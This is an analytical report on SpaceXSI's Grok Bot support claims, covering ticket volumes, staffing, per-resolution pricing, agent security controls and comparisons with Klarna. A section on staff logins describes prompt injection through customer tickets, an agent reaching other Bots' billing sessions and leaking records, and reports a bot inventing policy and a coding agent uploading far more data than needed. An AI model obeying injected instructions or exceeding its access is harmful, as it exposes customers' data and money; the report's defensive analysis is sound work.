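After a 175% rise, a team gets 2.75 times as many tickets as before, so 1,000 a day become 2,750. If the number of staff stays the same, the number of tickets per person rises by the same factor, although Grok Bot may handle many of them.

The real increase depends on the starting point. SpaceXSI says that its "new combined team" saw the rise, which most naturally means that it compared the new volume with both teams' total before the merger. But it could have compared the new volume with Cursor's alone. If Cursor was getting 1,000 tickets a day and the xAI side 600, a 175% rise over the two together would mean 4,400 tickets a day. A 175% rise over Cursor alone would mean 2,750, only 72% more than the 1,600 that the two teams were already handling. In that case, the merger would have brought in extra staff along with the extra tickets, so hiring nobody would be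 much less impressive.

The period is also unclear. The merged team was only 39 days old when the post appeared. Many new users arrived in that time as the company widened access to the beta, including to all of Cursor's team plans, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot is now included with more plans* (2026). Comparing an average week in July with an average week in September would capture this growth fairly well. Comparing July with the busiest week would give a higher figure, and the week before the post was probably busy. Pingoru's *Investigating service degradation* (2026), an outage tracker page, lists five Cursor incidents between September 17 and 22, including a major one on September 18 that affected Grok Bot.

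A daily ticket count for each month would resolve most of this uncertainty. The company has published a daily volume for a different service. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Grok Is Taking Over Starlink Support* (2026) reported in August that the company's voice agent was resolving more than 15,000 support and sales calls a day for Starlink.

### How big a team would need 200 more people?

If a team needs staff in proportion to its tickets, 175% more tickets require 175% more people. If that increase equals the 200 extra people, the original team had about 114 people (200 ÷ 1.75) and would have grown to about 314.

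Neither team seems to have published its size, but there are clues about Cursor's. Nolan reported that Cursor had just over 300 employees in December 2025, so a support team of 114 would have been more than a third of the company. In March 2026 Cursor was still looking for the "first" managers of its support engineers, according to its job advertisement *Technical Support Engineering Manager*. A company with a hundred support engineers would normally have managers for them already, so Cursor probably had a few dozen at most, unless it hired very quickly over the summer. Most of the 114 would then have had to come from the xAI side, which is possible because Grok is a consumer product and such products can need large support teams.

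Staffing often grows more slowly than ticket volume because many new tickets repeat old questions, and one good help page or prewritten answer can deal with hundreds of them. If staff had to grow only half as fast as tickets, a 175% rise in tickets would require 87.5% more people. The company would then have needed 200 more people if its original team had about 229. The table shows roughly how many extra people teams of different sizes would need.

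| Team before the rise | Extra people if staffing keeps pace with tickets | Extra people if staffing grows half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 18 |
| 50 | 88 | 44 |
| 114 | 200 | 100 |
| 229 | 400 | 200 |

A small team could reach 200 only if the new tickets were much harder than the old ones. For a team of 50, each new ticket would have to take more than twice as much staff time as an old one. This could happen with a new product, because staff have no past answers to draw on.

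Figures from other software companies give a rough idea of how many tickets 200 people could handle. Granola, which makes a note-taking program, has five support staff and 2,000 tickets a month, or 400 per person, according to Plain's *How Granola’s support team learned to ship product*. Sourcegraph, which sells code search to large engineering teams, has 20 support staff for 4,000 tickets, or 200 per person, according to another customer story from Plain. At those rates, 200 people would handle 40,000 to 80,000 tickets a month.

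SpaceXSI could have had enough extra tickets to occupy 200 people at Granola's or Sourcegraph's pace. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, told analysts that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in October, twice as many as in September, Osmonbekov reported. If the roughly 400,000 users in September accounted for all the extra tickets, one in every five to ten of them would have had to write in each month. That rate seems high but possible for a beta with frequent outages, and customers of the company's other products write in too.

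Cursor's support engineers may have worked faster than that, because they already had AI tools. If those tools made the team about three times as productive overall, work that would take 200 people by hand would take about 67 with the tools Cursor had in March. Unless SpaceXSI allowed for this, about two thirds of the 200 avoided hires would be due to software that predates Grok Bot.

Granola's growth also suggests that support staff don't have to increase as fast as demand. Its users grew a hundredfold while it was using Plain's ticket software, and it didn't expand its support team to match. Plain published this to sell its own product, but if a company can grow that much without hiring in proportion, projections that multiply staff by ticket growth will often be too high.

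### Hiring before and after the merger

SpaceXSI could hardly have added 200 people by September 22. It would have had to hire about five a day, weekends included, and train them on products that were changing every week. Without Grok Bot, the realistic options over those five weeks were a longer queue, staff borrowed from other departments or an outside contractor. Grok Bot's paid users doubled between September and October, so the number of tickets probably kept rising. If the team had still hired nobody by the end of the year, that would be much stronger evidence than five weeks without hiring.

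Cursor was recruiting support staff until shortly before the merger. It advertised for support engineers in the Americas on April 15, and the listing (*Technical Support Engineer*) was still on its website in May. In June it was also looking for someone to run its help center, forum and AI support (*Director, Digital Support*). People who accepted such jobs in June or July might have started around the time of the merger, adding to the team's capacity without counting as new hires after August 14.

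Two job listings under the SpaceXSI name seem at first to contradict the claim. One, Cursor's *Technical Support Engineering Leader, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand, Indonesia*, appeared on a job board in early November. It is for the first support leader in the Asia-Pacific region, who would "lead, mentor, and grow a team". The other, SpaceXSI's *Support Agent, X Money*, is for support staff in Texas for X's payments service.

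Neither listing shows that the company hired anyone. The Texas listing was more than six months old, yet its company description mentions Grok Bot, which came out only in August. The company evidently updates the standard text on old listings, so the Asia-Pacific listing may also be older than it looks. X Money may also have a separate support team. But if SpaceXSI was still trying to fill the Asia-Pacific job in November, it expected to need more support staff eventually, even with Grok Bot.

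The company's accounting department makes a more modest claim about its own Bots. Bains and colleagues write that the Bots let the department handle more work "without increasing headcount at the same rate", which could be true even if the department is still hiring. For a growing business, this is easier to believe than a permanent end to hiring.

### Other ways to absorb the tickets

Cursor's earlier automation can explain a further rise in capacity only if its benefits were still spreading after August 14, for example because staff from the xAI side were learning the methods that Fisher and Hudson describe. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

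Merging two teams can also create capacity, because each team needs enough people for its own busiest hours and has some idle time in the others. If Cursor's customers write mostly during the working day and Grok's mostly in the evening, a merged team can move people to whichever queue is longer. The support team may also have had fewer billing questions to handle, because by November the accounting department had its own Billing Support Bot. It is unclear how much either change contributed.

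Many of the extra tickets may have been easy repeats from outages. IncidentSweep cleared its batch of 204 tickets, which Bowie and Hopkinson describe, on the same day as the major Grok Bot incident. If a team that normally gets 100 tickets a day gets 175 more one day, all about the same failure, its volume rises by 175%, but the extra work may take less than half an hour once engineers have fixed the fault. Grok Bot would deserve some credit for sorting the batch, but a team without it wouldn't have hired 175% more people for that day.

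New users also ask questions that take little investigation. Osmonbekov describes a user who wrote to Musk on X to ask for a reset because their Grok Bot allowance had run out four days early. Support can answer most requests like this with a single rule, although deciding what that rule should be is hard.

A company can also avoid hiring by making customers wait. If 2,750 tickets arrive each day and the team closes 2,500, the backlog reaches 9,750 after 39 days, and a new customer waits about four days for an answer. Both headline claims, that tickets rose by 175% and that nobody joined the team, would still be true. There is no evidence that this happened at SpaceXSI, but the opening of the post doesn't rule it out, because it gives neither the number of open tickets nor the time customers wait.

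SpaceXSI could also have used outside contractors. Many companies pay specialist firms to answer routine tickets, and those firms' staff don't appear on the company's own payroll. SpaceXSI says it has not had to "hire any new people", which most readers would take to rule out contractors too, though the company could easily say so explicitly. Nothing public suggests that it brought in an outside firm after the merger.

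### How a resolution rate can rise while service worsens

A buyer deciding whether to copy SpaceXSI would need to know both how many tickets the merged team gets and how well it serves its customers. The table lists five useful measures, none of which appear in the opening of the September post.

| Measure | What it would show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tickets resolved without a person | How much of the work Grok Bot does alone | It depends on what counts as resolved |
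| Reopened tickets | How often the first answer failed | It misses customers who give up or open a new ticket |
| Customer satisfaction | Whether customers feel that support helped them | Only some customers answer surveys |
| Response time | How long customers wait | An instant but useless reply improves it |
| Error rate | How often replies and actions are wrong | It depends on who checks and how they choose the tickets |

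A company that reports only one of these can easily give the wrong impression. If 1,000 customers write in during one month, and staff solve 800 of their problems, close those tickets and leave the rest open, the resolution rate is 80%.

The next month, another 1,000 customers write in with similar problems. An AI agent now replies to everyone within a minute, and the software closes any ticket if the customer doesn't write back for three days. The agent solves 700 problems. Of the other 300 customers, 200 give up and 100 write back to complain. The software closes 900 tickets, including the 200 from customers who gave up. Replies are faster and the resolution rate has risen from 80% to 90%, but the share of customers who got help has fallen from 80% to 70%.

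Poor answers can also raise the number of tickets. If the 100 customers who complain open new tickets instead of replying to the old ones, the month's total rises from 1,000 to 1,100, even though no more people need help. Some of SpaceXSI's 175% could in principle be repeat contacts. The company could check this by counting customers as well as tickets.

No single measure would catch every failure in this example. The reopening rate would count the 100 customers who wrote back on the same ticket, but not the 200 who gave up. A satisfaction survey might reach some of those 200, but people who have given up on a company may not answer its survey. The most reliable check would be for someone to read a random sample of closed tickets and find out whether each problem had gone away. The sample would have to include tickets handled by human support staff, who also make mistakes, so that the bot's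 results could be compared with theirs.

SpaceXSI probably has much of this information. Cursor's June advertisement for a head of digital support lists resolution, quality and "customer effort" (how much trouble a customer has to go to for an answer) among the things that person would measure. *AI-powered customer support*, a SpaceXSI product page, advertises a 60% reduction in first-response time and three times as many tickets per agent. The second figure is close to the 2.75 times that the September post implies, but both figures appear at the top of the page, where no customer is named, so they can't serve as independent confirmation.

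### What customers have said

Customers can report problems that a company's own account leaves out. Before the merger, a Cursor customer started a forum thread called *How to get in touch with a human being at cursor?*, complaining that the company seemed to have no human support staff. Another user suggested the forum as a good place to get attention. Someone from Cursor then contacted the customer and was helpful, but the customer still couldn't find anyone who would listen to their billing problem.

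The thread was online by March 2026, around when Fisher and Hudson described their faster methods. Both accounts may be accurate. A support engineer with good tools can solve technical problems quickly while a customer with a billing dispute makes no progress, especially if AI handles the first replies. The same complaint in October would not by itself show that Grok Bot had made Cursor's support worse, because customers were already making it in March.

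Since August, outside reports have covered the products more than the support team. Pingoru's log shows that customers had several reasons to write in during September, but not how long they waited for an answer. The customer in Osmonbekov's article publicly made a request about an allowance to Musk, the chief executive. Support may have already refused, or the customer may have just thought Musk would be quicker.

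Posts like these are a poor guide to how often support fails, because people who get a good answer rarely start a thread. If a team handled 60,000 tickets a month, an illustrative number, and failed on only 1% of them, that would still be 600 failures, enough to fill a forum with complaints. A quiet forum would also be weak evidence that support is working, since many customers cancel without posting. Complaints are most useful for finding particular kinds of failure, such as a billing problem that no person will look at. To estimate how common those failures are, someone would have to pick closed tickets at random and ask the customers, a week or two later, whether the problem was gone.

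## What does a resolved ticket cost?

SpaceXSI says that it has resolved tickets with Grok Bot "for as low as $0.20 to $0.30", and that traditional AI support tools charge a flat $1 to $4 per resolution. The best-known rivals do charge about $1 to $2, but SpaceXSI is comparing its cheapest tickets with other companies' standard prices. The comparison also leaves out the tickets that people still have to handle, which usually cost far more than the AI does.

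### Paying for results or for usage

Under per-resolution pricing, a company pays a fee for each ticket the AI tool resolves. The company usually pays nothing if the tool fails and passes the ticket to a person. Under usage-based pricing, the company pays for the computing work whether or not the tool resolves the ticket. Sellers generally measure this work in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

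Each Grok Bot subscription includes a weekly usage allowance, and customers who exceed it pay for the extra tokens, according to SpaceXSI's *Meet Grok Bot*. The Premium plan costs $30 a month. Super costs $100 and allows 3.5 times as much usage as Premium, and Ultra costs $200 and allows 12 times as much. A task that uses 25 cents' worth of a Premium plan would therefore use about 14 cents' worth of an Ultra plan. *Meet Grok Bot* doesn't give the size of the Premium allowance, so a buyer can't use it to work out how many tickets any plan would cover.

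The lowest price has changed several times. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* put it at $120 a month in August. That is less than Beliūnas's starting figure, probably because Constellation Research counted seats on Cursor's premium team plan. The lowest price fell to $20 later that month and was $30 by early November. Parvez (2026) called the range of plans a "jumble" in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing*.

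SpaceXSI also points out that usage is "already included in your plan", so a company with unused allowance would pay nothing extra for a few tickets. But if each ticket uses 25 cents' worth of a Premium plan, the plan covers only 120 tickets a month, even if the Bot does nothing else. A support team with thousands of tickets would have to buy many plans or extra tokens.

### What other tools charge

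The AI support agent Fin costs $0.99 per outcome, according to Fin's *Get the #1 AI Agent with any helpdesk*. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin's maker, formerly called Intercom, on September 10 (Salesforce, 2026). Customers who use Fin with another company's ticket software must buy at least 50 outcomes a month. Those who use Intercom's ticket software also pay at least $29 a month for each employee who uses it.

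Intercom doesn't charge when Fin only passes a conversation to a person. It does charge $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure the company designed to end with a handoff, so the company pays for some tickets that staff still have to finish. A ticket counts as resolved if the customer asks for no more help, which includes going quiet for 24 hours (Abbas, 2026, *How Much Does Intercom Fin Cost in 2026?*), so the company can also pay when a customer gives up in frustration.

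Zendesk, another maker of ticket software, charges $1.50 per resolution to companies that commit to a volume in advance and $2.00 to others, according to *How Much Does Zendesk AI Cost in 2026?* (Abbas, 2026). Both groups also pay $19 to $169 a month for each support employee. Coworker's *Zendesk AI Pricing in 2026* (2026) says Zendesk doesn't publish its per-resolution rate, and the reported rates come from customers and outside analysts. A reseller's listing, Builtfirst's *Zendesk AI Agents Essential*, also starts at $1.50.

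Zendesk's definition of a resolution is stricter than Fin's. According to My AskAI's *Zendesk AI Pricing Explained*, the AI must solve the problem without a person, the ticket must stay closed for 72 hours, and a language model must agree that the customer got an answer. A $1.50 resolution from Zendesk may therefore be worth more than a $0.99 one from Fin. SpaceXSI gives its own price in the opening of its post but doesn't define a resolved ticket there, so it is hard to tell whether Zendesk's price or Fin's is the better comparison.

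None of these prices is close to $4. SpaceXSI may have been thinking of contracts that vendors negotiate privately with large companies. Featurebase's *How Much Does Intercom's Fin AI Cost?* (2026) advertises an agent at half Fin's price per resolution, or about $0.50. Grok Bot's best-case cost is still lower than any of these prices.

### Why the average is higher than the best case

"As low as" describes the cheapest tickets, and a few difficult ones can raise the average considerably. Suppose that out of 100 tickets, 70 are simple and cost $0.25 each, 25 need more research and cost $1 each, and five need long investigations and cost $6 each. The total is $72.50, or about $0.73 per ticket. The five long investigations account for $30 of that, more than the $17.50 spent on all 70 simple tickets.

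The cost per ticket also depends on how many tickets are in a run. If a sweep like the one on September 18 used $50 of computing (an invented figure), its 204 tickets would cost about $0.25 each, compared with $5 each if there were only ten. A month with several large outages could therefore have an unusually low cost per ticket even if the Bot were no cheaper to run.

Under usage pricing, the company also pays for failed attempts. If every attempt costs $0.25 and 80% succeed, the company pays about $0.31 for each ticket that the Bot resolves. If half succeed, it pays $0.50, and if only a quarter succeed, it pays $1, about the same as for Fin. The true costs would probably be higher, because an agent that can't find the answer may try many things before it stops. It is unclear whether SpaceXSI's $0.20 to $0.30 includes failed attempts.

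With per-resolution pricing, the seller bears this risk. Aisling O'Reilly, Intercom's head of pricing, defended the approach in Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*: "The value comes from the outcome, not the activity." But the seller earns more if it counts resolutions generously. A seller that charges for usage has no reason to do that, but it earns more when its agent takes unnecessary steps. Grok Bot's costs are also hard to predict because customers can't see which language model it selects for a task.

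### The tickets left for people

The average cost of a ticket, whoever finishes it, is

a + (1 − p)h

where *a* is the AI cost per ticket, *p* is the share of tickets resolved without a person, and *h* is the cost of human handling. The company pays *a* on every ticket because the Bot tries them all, and it pays *h* only on the share that the Bot can't resolve.

Suppose *a* is $0.25, *p* is 80% and *h* is $10. The average cost per ticket is then $0.25 + 0.2 × $10 = $2.25. If the tool instead charged $1 per resolution, the company would pay only for the 80% of tickets it resolves, or $0.80 per ticket on average. Adding the same $2 for human work gives $2.80. These inputs are invented, but $10 is a reasonable figure for human handling, which Sacra's *Intercom monetizes AI per resolution* estimates at $10 to $15.

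| Share resolved without a person | Human cost per ticket | Total at $0.25 per attempt | Total at $1 per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $5.25 | $5.50 |
| 70% | $3.00 | $3.25 | $3.70 |
| 80% | $2.00 | $2.25 | $2.80 |
| 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $1.90 |
| 95% | $0.50 | $0.75 | $1.45 |

When the AI resolves 80% of tickets, human work makes up 89% of the total cost with usage pricing and 71% with the $1 fee. The usage-priced AI costs a quarter as much per attempt as the $1 tool does per resolution, but the whole operation is only about 20% cheaper. The $1 tool would match that total if it resolved just over 86% of tickets while the usage-priced AI stayed at 80%. The share of tickets a tool really resolves therefore usually matters more to a buyer than its price. Price matters more when nearly every ticket is resolved. If both tools resolve 95%, the $1 tool costs almost twice as much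 overall.

The cost of human handling can also change. If the Bot takes the easy tickets, people will be left with the harder ones. If that raises *h* to $15, the totals at 80% would be $3.25 and $3.80. But if Cursor's earlier AI tools had already made its support engineers three times as fast, *h* might be only $3.33, and the totals would fall to about $0.92 and $1.47.

The formula leaves out the cost of checking the Bot's work. An employee who costs $30 an hour and spends half a minute approving a reply adds $0.25, as much as the AI costs in this example. Batch approval is much cheaper, at about $0.025 per ticket if the same employee approves 204 tickets in ten minutes. But quick approvals catch fewer mistakes, and one mistaken $60 refund in every 200 tickets would add $0.30 per ticket, more than the AI costs.

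### "Unsustainably high"

Customers pay a low price for Grok Bot, but Musk wrote on November 1 that the cost of serving it "was unsustainably high relative to revenue". He was replying to the user who had asked him on X for a reset of their allowance.

SpaceXSI deliberately cut usage limits, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became 'unsustainably high'*. Some users saw their weekly usage jump from 50% to 100%, and Musk confirmed that this was not a fault, as 黄 (2026) reported in *Grok Bot暗暗砍额度，马斯克承认：成本难持续*, citing TechCrunch. One user said the cap had been halved, and another calculated that Grok Bot had become about three times as expensive, according to TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026). The company had published no new limits by November 3, and it was unclear whether the cuts affected every plan. The monthly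 prices that TechSpot listed match those on the current plan page, so affected users got less usage for the same money.

The cuts came after the number of paid weekly users doubled between September and October. Musk told analysts that these subscribers were also using Grok Bot more each week. A subscriber who uses more of an allowance adds to SpaceXSI's computing costs without paying more. Osmonbekov explains that agents are especially expensive because they work through many steps to complete a task.

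Other companies have the same problem. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that the company's Muse agent was costly to run and that Meta expected to make its computing ten times as efficient within a year. OpenAI acknowledged that its Dots agents were "compute heavy" (Forlini, 2026, *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'*).

SpaceX can afford to subsidize Grok Bot for a while. Its AI division made an operating profit of $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But much of the division's revenue growth came from renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Musk wants to divide capacity equally between such customers and SpaceX's own products. SpaceX could otherwise rent out the computers that answer support tickets, so the lost rent is a cost of Grok Bot, though a figure such as $0.20 per ticket may not include it.

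### What Musk's statement means for the support figure

Musk was talking about the whole product and gave no figures for its costs or revenue, so his statement doesn't show that the support figure is wrong. If a customer pays $0.25 for a ticket that costs SpaceXSI $0.75 to process, SpaceXSI loses $0.50, but the customer's price is still $0.25.

SpaceXSI's figure of $0.20 to $0.30 could be a share of a subscription, the price of the tokens, or the company's own spending on computing, and these amounts can differ widely. TechSpot cites a June analysis of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's $200 subscription, which found that full use could amount to $14,000 at OpenAI's pay-per-use rates, 70 times as much. At that ratio, a ticket that used $0.25 of a subscription would cost $17.50 at pay-per-use rates. There is no evidence that the gap is this large for Grok Bot, but even a much smaller one would change the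 comparison with Fin.

The lower limits also make the September figure less useful to a company deciding whether to buy Grok Bot now. If a plan covers a third as much work as before, a ticket that used $0.25 of the plan now uses $0.75. The average cost in the 80% example then rises from $2.25 to $2.75, only five cents less than with the $1 tool. A company that pays for tokens would not see this increase unless SpaceXSI also raised its token rates.

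Grok Bot would still be much cheaper than having people handle every ticket. In the same example, it saves money as long as the AI costs less than $8 per ticket, because it avoids the $10 cost of human handling on 80% of tickets. Even if the true computing cost were ten times the reported $0.25, the average ticket would cost $4.50, less than half as much as human handling. High running costs would therefore weaken SpaceXSI's claim that Grok Bot is cheaper than rival AI tools much more than the case for using an AI agent at all.

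## What can go wrong when an agent works with staff logins?

If a support agent closes the wrong customer's account or sends someone's records to a stranger, the mistake can cost much more than the 25 cents the agent costs per ticket. Grok Bot usually works through an employee's own accounts, so it can do most of what that employee can do. In support, its tasks also come from messages that anyone on the internet can write.

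### False policies, wrong changes and hidden instructions

An agent can state a wrong answer as company policy, as Cursor's email bot Sam did in 2025. Staff logins make such an answer harder to trace. According to SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security*, a Bot has no identity of its own and acts as the signed-in user, so a ticket system may file its reply under an employee's name. SpaceXSI considers this an advantage because a named person is responsible for every action. In *Grok Bot explained*, Kira (2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter who called that person "the accountability sink". Kira writes for eesel AI, which sells a rival tool, but the objection is fair. A manager who looks up the ticket a month later will see the name of a colleague who may never have read the reply. A company can avoid this by connecting programs through a team or service account where Grok Bot allows it.

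The company can correct a false reply, but some account changes are hard to reverse. Suppose a customer whose employer has 40 Cursor seats writes "please close my account", meaning their own login, and the agent closes the employer's account. Bains and colleagues describe a Bot in SpaceXSI's accounting department that already checks contracts and sets up or closes customer accounts.

An approval request shows the employee what the Bot proposes to do, sometimes with a warning that the action is irreversible. But an employee in a hurry can press "Always allow", which saves a rule that lets similar actions run without approval unless Auto Review finds another reason to stop them. SpaceXSI recommends approving actions one at a time when they involve accounts or money.

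In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. This can work because a language model receives its user's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text, and it can treat part of the message as an instruction from its user. For example, a message that looks like a billing complaint might also ask the agent for another customer's details. An attacker can steal data this way only if the agent reads strangers' messages, has access to private records and can send information out, all of which are part of a support agent's normal job.

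Grok Bot labels outside content as untrusted before passing it to the model. Auto Review checks each action against the user's request, which doesn't include text in emails or on web pages. This works well for a research Bot, which never has a reason to follow instructions on a web page. Support is harder because the Bot is supposed to act on what customers write. For example, it has to consider a customer's refund request without letting the customer set the refund policy. SpaceXSI acknowledges that its defenses "reduce, but do not eliminate" the risk, and advises customers to require approval for consequential actions.

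### One computer for all of a user's Bots

Each user's cloud computer is a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system kernel and memory. The hardware keeps it separate from other users' machines, so one user's Bots can't reach another user's files. But all of a user's Bots share the same machine, so each of them can use its files, command-line credentials and open browser sessions.

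Commentators noticed this at launch. Kira quotes one of them, Shanaka Anslem Perera, who urged people to read the company's documentation before its marketing and pointed to the instruction "do not use separate Bots as a security boundary". SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* still contained the same wording on November 23.

Suppose a support employee named Maya has two Bots. One reads new tickets in Plain, and the other issues refunds through the billing website. Maya has told the first Bot to stay out of billing. If hidden instructions in a ticket mislead that Bot, it can open the browser session Maya started for the second one, because only a written instruction keeps it out. Deleting the ticket Bot afterwards would not sign the computer out of billing. For work that needs its own logins, SpaceXSI advises setting up a separate Cursor user, which comes with a separate computer.

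Hiding saved passwords from the model would not help Maya much, because the open session is enough to issue a refund.

McAteer (2026), in *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, describes connecting Grok Bot to Freshdesk, another ticket program, through a work account and having it check for new tickets every fifteen minutes. Logging in was all the setup it needed. The same login may also let the Bot do things unrelated to reading tickets, so a support team would be safer giving it an account with only the permissions the job requires.

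The warning about separate Bots still applies to Team Bots in private chats, because they usually work on the employee's cloud computer alongside that employee's personal Bots. In shared Slack channels, a Team Bot works on a separate computer, which keeps it away from employees' browser sessions.

Sharing a Bot creates another risk, because the apps, secrets and files that its owner adds work in every teammate's chat. SpaceXSI tells owners to add only what they are happy for everyone to use. By November, an administrator could also turn on an option, off by default, that let the people who manage a Team Bot share their own logins with it. Everyone using the Bot would then act through one person's account, and the ticket system might not show who had asked for a change. In chats where nobody can answer an approval request, a Team Bot runs without Auto Review unless the company enforces it.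 Support teams should check this setting before letting a Bot work unattended.

SpaceXSI's support team probably ran its Bots under one or more individual user accounts in September, since Team Bots came out after the post about the team's results. It is unclear whether these were employees' everyday accounts or accounts the company had created for the Bots.

### What the enterprise controls can stop

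SpaceXSI has kept adding to the access, network and audit controls it announced for large companies on September 3. The October 31 version of Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* listed no settings for shared logins or for blocking individual websites, but both were available by mid-November. The table shows the main controls as of November, most of which are available only to Enterprise customers.

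| Control | Risk it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access: administrators choose which groups can use Grok Bot | Bots in the hands of people who don't need them | An approved employee's Bot can still use all of that employee's permissions |
| Network: administrators limit which sites the Bots' computers can reach | A Bot sending customer data to an attacker's website | Every site is open until the company sets a policy |
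| Audit logs: a record of new Bots, access changes and scheduled routines | Unauthorized or careless changes to the setup | They don't show what a Bot did to a customer's account |
| Action Recording: a record of what Bots did | An unwanted change that nobody can explain | It is off by default and leaves out the content of messages |
| Enforced Auto Review: employees can't turn off the check on risky actions | Unwanted changes, including those that a prompt injection causes | The reviewer is itself a model and can misjudge an action |

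The network controls are the most direct defense against data theft, but they are less effective for support than for other kinds of work. If hidden instructions tell a Bot to upload customer records to an unfamiliar website, a list of approved sites will block the upload. But the company has to let the Bot use its ticket system, so an attacker who writes to support could receive the records in the Bot's reply. To prevent this, the company would have to review replies before they go out or limit the Bot to the records each ticket requires.

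Administrators can also leave gaps by accident. SpaceXSI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* points out that if they block the connector for a billing program, a Bot can still open the program's website in its browser. Conversely, a list of approved sites doesn't apply to most connected apps until an administrator turns on a second switch, because those connections run from Cursor's servers, not the Bot's computer.

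Enterprise customers can add another check, still in beta, that sends each request to their own security server before the model runs. The server can block a request that contains suspicious text from a ticket. New setups only record the requests they would have blocked until the company turns blocking on.

In August, Kira noted that an audit view of Bots' actions was still to come. Action Recording now provides much of this. It logs the messages a Bot sends through its connected tools and who or what approved each action, and keeps the record for 90 days. An investigator could compare the logged times with those in the ticket system to find out whether Maya or her Bot sent a particular reply. This would be harder if the Bot typed the reply into a website, because the log then records the pages it opened, the number of actions and the session length, but not the clicks or the text.

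None of these controls checks whether a reply is true. If the Bot invents a refund rule and sends it to the right customer through the approved ticket system, it breaks no network policy, and Auto Review may not flag it. A company can require a person to approve every outgoing message, but staff would then spend some of the time the Bot was meant to save. It is unclear which of these controls SpaceXSI uses in its support operation.

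### Evidence from other Grok products

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a failure of the rebuilt support operation by early December 2026, but individual runs did go wrong. SpaceXSI says it used traces to see where the Bot "had gone off course", but it doesn't say how often this happened or whether any of the mistakes reached customers. Outsiders would have trouble noticing them, because a customer who gets a wrong answer may not know that it is wrong or that a Bot wrote it.

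Tests of Grok models can't fill this gap, because it is not known which model handled SpaceXSI's tickets. Grok Bot selects a model for each request, and the mix can change at any time. Grok 4.7, the company's newest model when the support post appeared, probably didn't produce the September results, because SpaceXSI announced it on September 21, one day before the post and three days after IncidentSweep closed its 204 tickets. A company buying Grok Bot now can't be sure which model will handle its tickets either, since SpaceXSI doesn't let customers choose or restrict the models.

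Another Grok product has raised doubts about how SpaceXSI handles customers' data. In July 2026, a security researcher found that the company's coding agent at the time, Grok Build (a name it later gave to Cursor), was copying customers' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. In one test, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information*. Repositories often contain passwords and access keys, so some customers may have had to replace theirs.

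The uploads seemed to stop soon after the researcher published, even though customers hadn't installed an update. Musk promised the company would delete everything it had collected. It remained unclear how many customers the problem affected, whether anyone had looked at the data, and how customers could confirm the deletion.

The Grok Build incident shows that the company released an agent that took far more data than its task required, and that an outsider exposed this. Grok Bot is a separate product, and the incident is not evidence that it also collects too much. Grok Build sent files from customers' own computers, where a researcher could measure what left. Grok Bot works on computers in Cursor's cloud, so most customers would find similar behavior harder to detect. Enterprise customers can install their own monitoring software on those computers, but the people whose names and billing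 details are in the tickets cannot.

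## How does the case compare with other companies?

SpaceXSI published its results less than six weeks after the merger. Several companies made similar claims in 2024 and 2025, long enough ago for outsiders to see what followed. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said an AI assistant was doing the work of hundreds of people, but later went back to hiring people. Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew its job cuts within weeks. Salesforce shrank its support staff by almost half.

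### Klarna's first month

Klarna lets shoppers pay later or in installments. In February 2024, one month after its OpenAI-powered assistant went live worldwide, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time human agents and would add about $40 million to that year's profit. It also reported that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and that resolving a problem took less than two minutes, down from 11.

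Klarna's figure of 700 was an estimate, like SpaceXSI's 200 avoided hires, but Klarna's other numbers allow a rough check. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours. A full-time employee works around 160 hours a month, so handling the month's chats one at a time would have taken about 2,600 people. Klarna's figure works only if each person handles almost four chats at once, or if many of the conversations would never have needed a person. Both are plausible, but small changes in these assumptions can change the estimate by hundreds of employees.

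According to Fortune (2024), the assistant had fundamentally changed how Klarna hired, which was bad news for anyone but engineers. Customer Experience Dive, a trade publication, reported that the company laid off workers and paused hiring as it prepared to go public.

### Klarna hires people again

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that customers should always be able to speak to a human, and the company began recruiting what he called an "Uber type" support workforce. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna had also let go of people who knew how the company worked. Leggett called Klarna "almost the poster child for bad AI deployment".

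Klarna maintained that satisfaction had not dropped. Both accounts could be true, because average satisfaction can hold steady even when it falls sharply on difficult questions. Suppose 90 of every 100 questions are simple, and the share of satisfied customers rises from 80% to 85% on those but falls from 80% to 40% on the other ten. Overall satisfaction then rises from 80% to 80.5%.

Klarna's evidence on quality also seems to be old. In May 2025 a spokesperson said that the assistant handled two-thirds of inquiries, had cut repeat issues by 25% and had improved response times by 82%. The first two figures are the same as in the February 2024 announcement. The third matches a fall from 11 minutes to two, so it may be the same measurement under another name. If so, all three figures date from the assistant's first month, more than a year earlier.

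Klarna kept using AI. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Yet the company spent $50 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Leggett wondered how much of the savings story was meant to make Klarna look good before its share sale.

The rise in spending is compatible with savings, because Klarna was growing. Its active users increased by 32% over the same year, to 114 million, while these costs rose by 19%. The cost per active user therefore fell from about 49 cents a quarter to 44 cents, or by roughly 10%. That gain is much smaller than "two-thirds of chats" might suggest, perhaps partly because the cost category includes work other than answering customers.

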